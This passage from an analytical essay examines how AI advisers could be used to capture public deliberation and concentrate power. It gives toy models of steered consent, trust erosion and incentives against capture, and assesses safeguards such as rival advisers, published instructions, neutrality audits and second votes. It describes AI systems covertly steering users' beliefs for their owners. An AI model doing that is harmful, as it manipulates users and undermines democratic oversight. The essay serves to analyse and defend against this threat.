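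Most of the risk in Torges's estimate involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8 per cent, mainly because their own governments could notice and stop them. Torges says the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model that also relies on gut estimates. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

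A small group might gain control without a coup. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of Forethought described a future in which voters grow rich and keep voting, while a few oligarchs shape the information they receive and the ideologies they adopt. She also said that checks and balances that evolved over centuries at human speed may not work at the speed of AI.

### How capture can make reflection harmful

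Someone who loses to a dictator's army knows that she has lost, and she can keep her convictions, teach them to her children and wait for the army to weaken. If she instead reaches the dictator's conclusions through a discussion she trusts, she will defend them as her own and may think that people who still disagree haven't reflected enough.

Suppose a ruler who relies on force has a 5 per cent chance of losing power each year, so his rule lasts 20 years on average. If he has steered public deliberation so that people accept his values, the chance is 0.5 per cent and the average is 200 years. Suppose also that some moral view counts each year of his rule as a loss of one unit. Without public deliberation, there is a 10 per cent chance that he takes power by force, so the expected loss is 2 units. With it, nobody can take power by force, but there is a 5 per cent chance that he captures the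 deliberation and rules that way, so the expected loss is 10 units. Deliberation halves the chance of tyranny, but on this view it is worse overall unless its other benefits are worth more than 8 units.

The example assumes that steered consent lasts longer than force. That may be true if rulers need many people's cooperation. Dean Ball notes in *These Parchment Barriers* that power has always depended on willing soldiers, officials and taxpayers. A ruler who can shape their opinions removes the main check on him. But Ball, who works at OpenAI, warns that machines may soon replace much of that cooperation. A ruler with an army of obedient machines could hold power by force for centuries and would gain less from consent. Persuasion faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which also suggests that consent would have to be constantly renewed.

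Even the suspicion of capture does harm. In the earlier example, a woman's confidence in her view fell from 90 per cent to about 69 when one careful person rejected it. If she thinks there is an even chance that somebody steered him into rejecting it, her confidence should fall only to about 86 per cent. The effect is larger if a hundred people share one adviser, who is equally likely to steer all of them into rejecting her view or to steer nobody. If all hundred reject it, her confidence should stay at about 90 per cent, because people who weren't steered would hardly ever all reject it. She therefore learns almost nothing from them about her view, even though the adviser might have been honest.

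Whoever captures a deliberation may well count the capture as a gain. If the head of an AI company secretly persuaded everyone to stop eating meat, animals would suffer less, and many vegans who would never have done it might think the world had improved. By the sign test, a programme of reflection could be good on their view because he had captured it. But a Baptist who thinks faith has no worth unless people choose it freely would gain nothing if her church captured everyone's advisers. Someone unsure of her values would also lose her best chance of finding out she was wrong if her side did the same.

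Each group should also consider that another group might gain control of the deliberation. Suppose five groups each value an open deliberation at 40, their own capture of it at 100 and another group's capture at 0. If each is equally likely to win a struggle for control, the struggle has an expected value of 20 for each group, so all five should prefer to keep the process open. A group would prefer the struggle only if its chance of winning was above 40 per cent. Agreements against capture are therefore easier to reach before any group has a clear lead.

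### What safeguards leave open

People can protect themselves by consulting rival advisers. If five advisers each independently have a 20 per cent chance of leaning a particular way, the chance that all five do is about 0.03 per cent. Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading companies' models are close in ability, so users can switch without losing much. She also expects that people may need AI to filter out AI propaganda, which would make the choice of filter very important.

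But Cotra thinks developers will probably train their systems in broadly similar ways, so the systems' leanings may be far from independent. The rivals may also all have to obey one government, as AI services offered to the public in mainland China do. They also depend on a few suppliers. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. And if each group picks the adviser that flatters it, competition will prevent capture by any single party but leave people talking with those who already agree with them, as they did in Boulder and Colorado Springs.

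Published instructions let outsiders catch the crudest steering. A company would be embarrassed to publish a rule telling its model to ignore criticism of the owner. However, readers must trust that the company is using the text it publishes, and instructions show little about what a model learned in training. xAI had promised to publish Grok's instructions before the trouble of July 2025.

Auditors can test how a model behaves, regardless of its instructions. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, offers a standard they could use. On a controversial topic, an answer should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, and from the same percentage of each. An auditor can measure this without deciding which side is right, but someone must still decide which sides to count. For example, socialists and conservatives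 might both approve of an answer about schools that ignores Amish views. The test would also miss an adviser that answers every question fairly but keeps raising the questions that help one side. An audit can also give one group control, since whoever writes the test decides what every model must say to pass.

A right to leave helps people who realise that someone is steering them. A congregation could stop using an adviser that kept undermining its members' faith, and the threat of losing users might restrain the adviser's owner. The right does little for people the adviser has already persuaded, because they won't want to leave. It also can't protect those who do leave from decisions that everyone else makes. If the majority follows an AI's advice and votes to settle other planets, a village that never consulted the AI will still live with the result.

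Reversible decisions limit the damage from any capture that people later discover. Because persuasion fades, a society could hold a second vote a year after a deliberation ended, and confirm an important decision only if it passed both times. Citizens would need to stop consulting the same adviser on that question between the votes, or the adviser would continue to steer them. The second vote would also fail as a safeguard if the first decision had given whoever captured the process control of the schools, the courts or the vote count. The society should therefore settle who controls the advisers before it deliberates on any question whose answer could change that.
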